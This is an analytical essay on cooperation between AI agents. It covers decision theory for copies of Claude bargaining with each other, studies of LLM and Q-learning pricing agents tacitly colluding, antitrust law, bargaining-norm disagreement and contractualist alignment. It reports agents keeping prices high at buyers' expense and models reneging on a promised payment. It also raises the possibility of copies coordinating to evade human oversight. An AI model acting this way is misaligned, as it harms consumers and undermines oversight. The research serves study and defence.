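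Claude imagines giving the same response to many different people and weighs the total benefit and harm. This resembles universalizing, but a Kantian player imagines many agents making the same choice and affecting one another. Claude's exercise would cover social dilemmas if Claude imagined 1,000 negotiations in which it might be on either side. The share of those negotiations with a copy of Claude on the other side would then serve as *m* in the developer's formula.

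Askell and colleagues consider that the other negotiator may be another instance of Claude. They want Claude to be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, and they allow it to be suspicious of hostile ones, which is a mild form of conditional cooperation. But the rule against representing the other side doesn't determine whether two copies should cooperate in the base game. Two loyal copies could both defect, as causal reasoners would, and get 1 for each client, or both cooperate, as functional reasoners would, and get 3 for each. Neither copy has to give any weight to the other's client, so the disagreement is purely about decision theory.

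In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Claude's constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. This omission matters if copies of Claude often negotiate with each other. Even without such a discussion, a model will pick up views on the subject from its training, as Claude Fable 5's preference for functional decision theory suggests.

There are good reasons to leave the choice of decision theory open, though. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed decision procedures because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change its wider character in unexpected ways. Functional decision theory also has unsolved problems, and a model committed to it might do something as strange for a client as taking the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example.

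Safety is another reason for caution. Askell and colleagues warn that a plausible chain of reasoning can lead to harmful actions, and that a model's errors can repeat across many conversations. They also tell Claude not to collude with its own copies in unsafe behaviour. A model that treats its copies' choices as a single decision could coordinate with them more easily, whether to get two clients a better deal or to evade human oversight.

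However, conditional cooperation depends on predictability. An agent that decides case by case is harder to predict than one with a known rule, so its partner has less reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues accept firm rules where mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or where the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation. Deals between agents that can't check each other's intentions often fit that description.

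A developer can give its model a firm rule without giving it a decision theory. The rule might be to keep every promise, cooperate with agents the model can verify follow the same rule, and otherwise do what is best for the client. The developer can justify this rule by its effect on clients, and two copies can follow it without agreeing on whether one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. But each copy has to follow the rule even when it could get its client 5 by breaking it. The models that withheld their last catering payment failed to do this, so a developer should test for this failure before release.

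## When cooperation between agents harms others or divides the gains unfairly

Two sellers' agents could follow such a rule correctly and end up fixing prices. Both sellers would earn more at their customers' expense.

The formula for the fishing lake also describes this case. Suppose two sellers with no costs produce *Q* units in total and sell them at a price of 12 − *Q*. If each makes a best reply to the other, they produce 4 units each and the price is 4. Two Kantian or superrational sellers produce 3 units each, which raises the price to 6.

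Buyers' surplus is the most buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay. The first unit in this market is worth 12 to its buyer and each further unit is worth a little less, so the surplus is *Q*²/2.

| | Output | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers make best replies | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Sellers cooperate | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
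| Highest total | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the sellers cooperate, they gain 4 and the buyers lose 14. The other 10 goes to nobody, because the sellers no longer produce two units that buyers value at 10 in total and that would have cost nothing to make.

Cooperation is a Pareto improvement if only the sellers count, but not if the buyers count too. Roemer's efficiency theorem does not rule out harm to the buyers, because it applies only to the players' payoffs. Someone might still defend the sellers' cooperation if the sellers were much poorer than the buyers, but would have to value a dollar to a seller at more than 3.5 times a dollar to a buyer.

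In the base game and the public goods game, nobody outside the game loses when the players cooperate. A developer that trains a model on such games and rewards it whenever the players do well together could be teaching it to form cartels.

### What pricing agents do

Economists worried about collusion between pricing programs before language models could set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning programs that competed in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge high prices without communicating, and their profits rose 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

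The programs cooperated conditionally. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs without memory couldn't punish and priced close to the competitive level. Kantian and superrational sellers would need neither memory nor punishment, so they could raise prices even in a market where they met only once.

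Q-learning programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on prices, which limited the practical danger. Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and showed it both sellers' past prices and its own sales, but didn't suggest cooperating or reveal that the rival was a program.

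The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. When the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the agents charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. When the prompt instead reiterated the importance of profit, they charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price. The researchers repeated the test of the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and the agents' profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

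Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They rewound some runs, erased an agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so avoiding a price war was at least part of the reason. A merchant could bring about such prices without meaning to. ChatGPT told the researchers, when they asked, that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

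Agents don't always keep prices high, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient language model agents raised prices by 36 per cent, but four raised them by only 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Agents told to give future profits little weight priced competitively, as did language models paired with a Q-learning program. Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, but they didn't tell the agents how much less later profits should count.

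A cartel with more members would also do more damage. In the example above, five sellers making best replies would produce 10 units, and total welfare would be 70. If they cut output to 6, total welfare would fall by 16, compared with a fall of 10 with two sellers. The most harmful cartels may therefore be the hardest for agents to sustain.

Agents' prices also depend on what they can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Most ordinary learning programs drive prices in this market almost down to cost. Language model agents kept prices high if they posted a new price every round and saw the full price history, including their rival's. Those that saw only summaries of their own results, and chose a mix of prices for 25 or 50 rounds at a time, ended up near the lowest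 prices.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' products differ. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices the most. The agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes when they saw full histories and the rival's prices, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they saw summaries without those prices. The researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

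Agents can also cooperate by not competing in the same markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets among themselves.

### Which high prices are illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between competitors. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, confirmed in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that the law requires a "meeting of the minds". The agents that Fish and colleagues tested made no agreement and only watched each other's prices. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically doesn't cover this kind of tacit collusion.

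Courts have mostly dealt with a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same pricing software. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), judges tend to let a case proceed if the competitors allegedly gave the software company confidential data that it pooled to recommend prices, and to dismiss claims that the competitors had an agreement if there was no pooling. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room prices through shared software. The only other appeals court to consider the issue had upheld a dismissal, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026).

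The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, also focuses on data. It lets RealPage use only rental data at least 12 months old, but doesn't ban pricing by algorithm. The department has since reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

Glad applies the same reasoning to language models. If two competitors feed confidential data into one model, each knowing that the data will shape the other's prices, prosecutors may find an agreement. A company can't excuse itself by blaming the model. But a case involving two agents that see only public prices would be much harder to prosecute, although the buyers in the example lose 14 whether or not the sellers agreed on a price.

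Antitrust law can also hinder cooperation meant to protect outsiders. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down development together. A slowdown could benefit people outside the companies if it made AI safer, but if it mainly kept out new competitors, it would harm them as collusion between sellers harms buyers.

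### Two fair agents and no deal

Agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would harm no outsider and both agents want to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, in which several efficient equilibria exist and the players prefer different ones. Suppose two companies' agents each choose a plan for a joint project and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

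| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximizes the companies' total payoff chooses plan A, which yields 5 rather than 4. An agent that maximizes the worse-off company's payoff chooses plan B, which gives that company 2 rather than 1. If the first agent follows the total-payoff norm and the second follows the worse-off norm, both companies get 0, even though neither agent has defected and both norms treat the companies impartially.

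A third norm, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, maximizes the product of the two companies' gains over having no deal. Plans A and B each give a product of 4, but a coin toss between them gives the companies average gains of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5.

This problem doesn't arise in the base game, where there is only one way to cooperate. Nor would it arise if one plan paid 3 and 2 and the other paid 2 and 3, because every impartial norm would accept a fair coin toss. In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, agents that had trained separately cooperated well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did much worse in unequal bargaining problems if they had learned different norms. In one game, agents punished partners who were following another fair norm because they mistook it for defection.

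The researchers' remedy is an agent with a list of norms it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different norm from that list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the norms. Such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

But a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If the first agent accepts both norms and the second insists on equality, they settle on plan B, and the first company gets 2 instead of 4. Each company therefore has a reason to give its agent only the norm that favours it, and if both do this, they get nothing.

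An enforceable payment would solve the problem in this example. If the agents choose plan A and the first company pays the second 1.5, each company ends up with 2.5. That gives the highest total, the best result for the worse-off company and the highest product, so all three norms allow it.

### Three ways to count everyone affected

An agent that cares about more than the players could apply any of three wider standards.

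| Standard | Question for the agent | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Which choice brings the most benefit overall? | How much each affected person gains or loses, on a common scale |
| Wider universalizing | What if everyone in a position like this did the same? | Which positions are alike, and how the policy would affect people in all of them |
| Agreement | What would everyone affected accept? | Who is a party, what each would gain, and what would happen without an agreement |

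In the market example, maximizing total welfare means producing 12 units and giving them away. With production costs, it would mean charging no more than the cost of the last unit. A seller could reasonably object to an agent that did this without permission. Giving the buyers less weight reduces the conflict, but two cooperating sellers who gave the buyers' surplus half the weight of their own profit would still produce only 8 units. Selfish sellers who make best replies also produce 8, and their agents don't need to know anything about the buyers' welfare.

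The common scale is a serious problem when the gains aren't all in money. In the bargaining example, suppose we measured the second company's gains in units a tenth as large, so that its 1 and 2 became 10 and 20. Plan B would now have the higher total (22 against 14), and plan A would be better for the company with the lower number (4 against 2). Both norms would favour a different plan than before, only because the units changed. Nash's product would still favour a coin toss.

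Buyers can't restrict output as sellers do, so an agent that wants to universalize over everyone affected has to ask a different question. It might ask what would happen if the sellers in every market cooperated. If all markets were like the example, a person whose share of all purchases equalled their share of all sales would lose 14 as a buyer for every 4 gained as a seller, and would reject the policy.

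However, someone whose share of purchases was less than two-sevenths of their share of sales would still gain. The owner of a large firm could therefore universalize sincerely and choose the cartel, while people who sell nothing would only lose. To avoid this, the agent would have to consider the policy from every position and find some way to weigh those positions against each other.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops the third standard. In contractualism, a choice is right if the people affected would agree to it under fair conditions, so each of them must expect to do better than without the agreement. The buyers would therefore reject the sellers' cartel. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring mutual benefit with Nash's product, extended to everyone affected. The formula works only if the agent first excludes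 any arrangement that leaves someone worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

If the parties can change only the output, they can't improve on the competitive result of 8 units, because producing less would hurt the buyers and producing more would hurt the sellers. But if the buyers can also pay a fixed fee, the sellers could produce 12 units and total welfare would rise by 8. The Nash product is highest when every party gains the same amount, so the buyers get a third of the 8 if they count as one party and 98 per cent of it if they count as 100 separate people.

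The alternative to an agreement matters just as much. If it were no trade at all, and the buyers counted as one party, each seller would get 24 and the buyers would get 24 between them, less than the 32 they get when the sellers compete. An agent could know everyone's preferences and still reach the wrong agreement by misjudging who counts as a party or what the alternative is. Two contractualist agents could also disagree about the bargaining rule, as in the joint project.

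Nobody can negotiate with everyone before every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose methods that take less effort. An agent might simulate the negotiation, universalize, use agreed weights for people's welfare, or follow a rule from an earlier agreement. It should choose a more demanding method only if the better decision is worth the extra effort.

The researchers tested part of this idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable collaborator's protected file. Models told to follow rules answered briefly but did badly when breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models that could choose between the two methods fell in between. Because the researchers defined the right answers as those the parties would agree to, the experiment shows that models can apply contractualism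 but not that contractualism is correct.

An agent that sets prices every day would usually need a rule. "Never agree on prices with a competitor" is easy to follow, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, because they made no agreement. "Never keep a price high for fear of a price war" would cover them, but to follow it, an agent would have to judge its own reasons correctly. The results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that hiding competitors' prices from the agent would be a simpler safeguard. But this would lower the profits of the people who deploy the agent, and they would have to agree to it.
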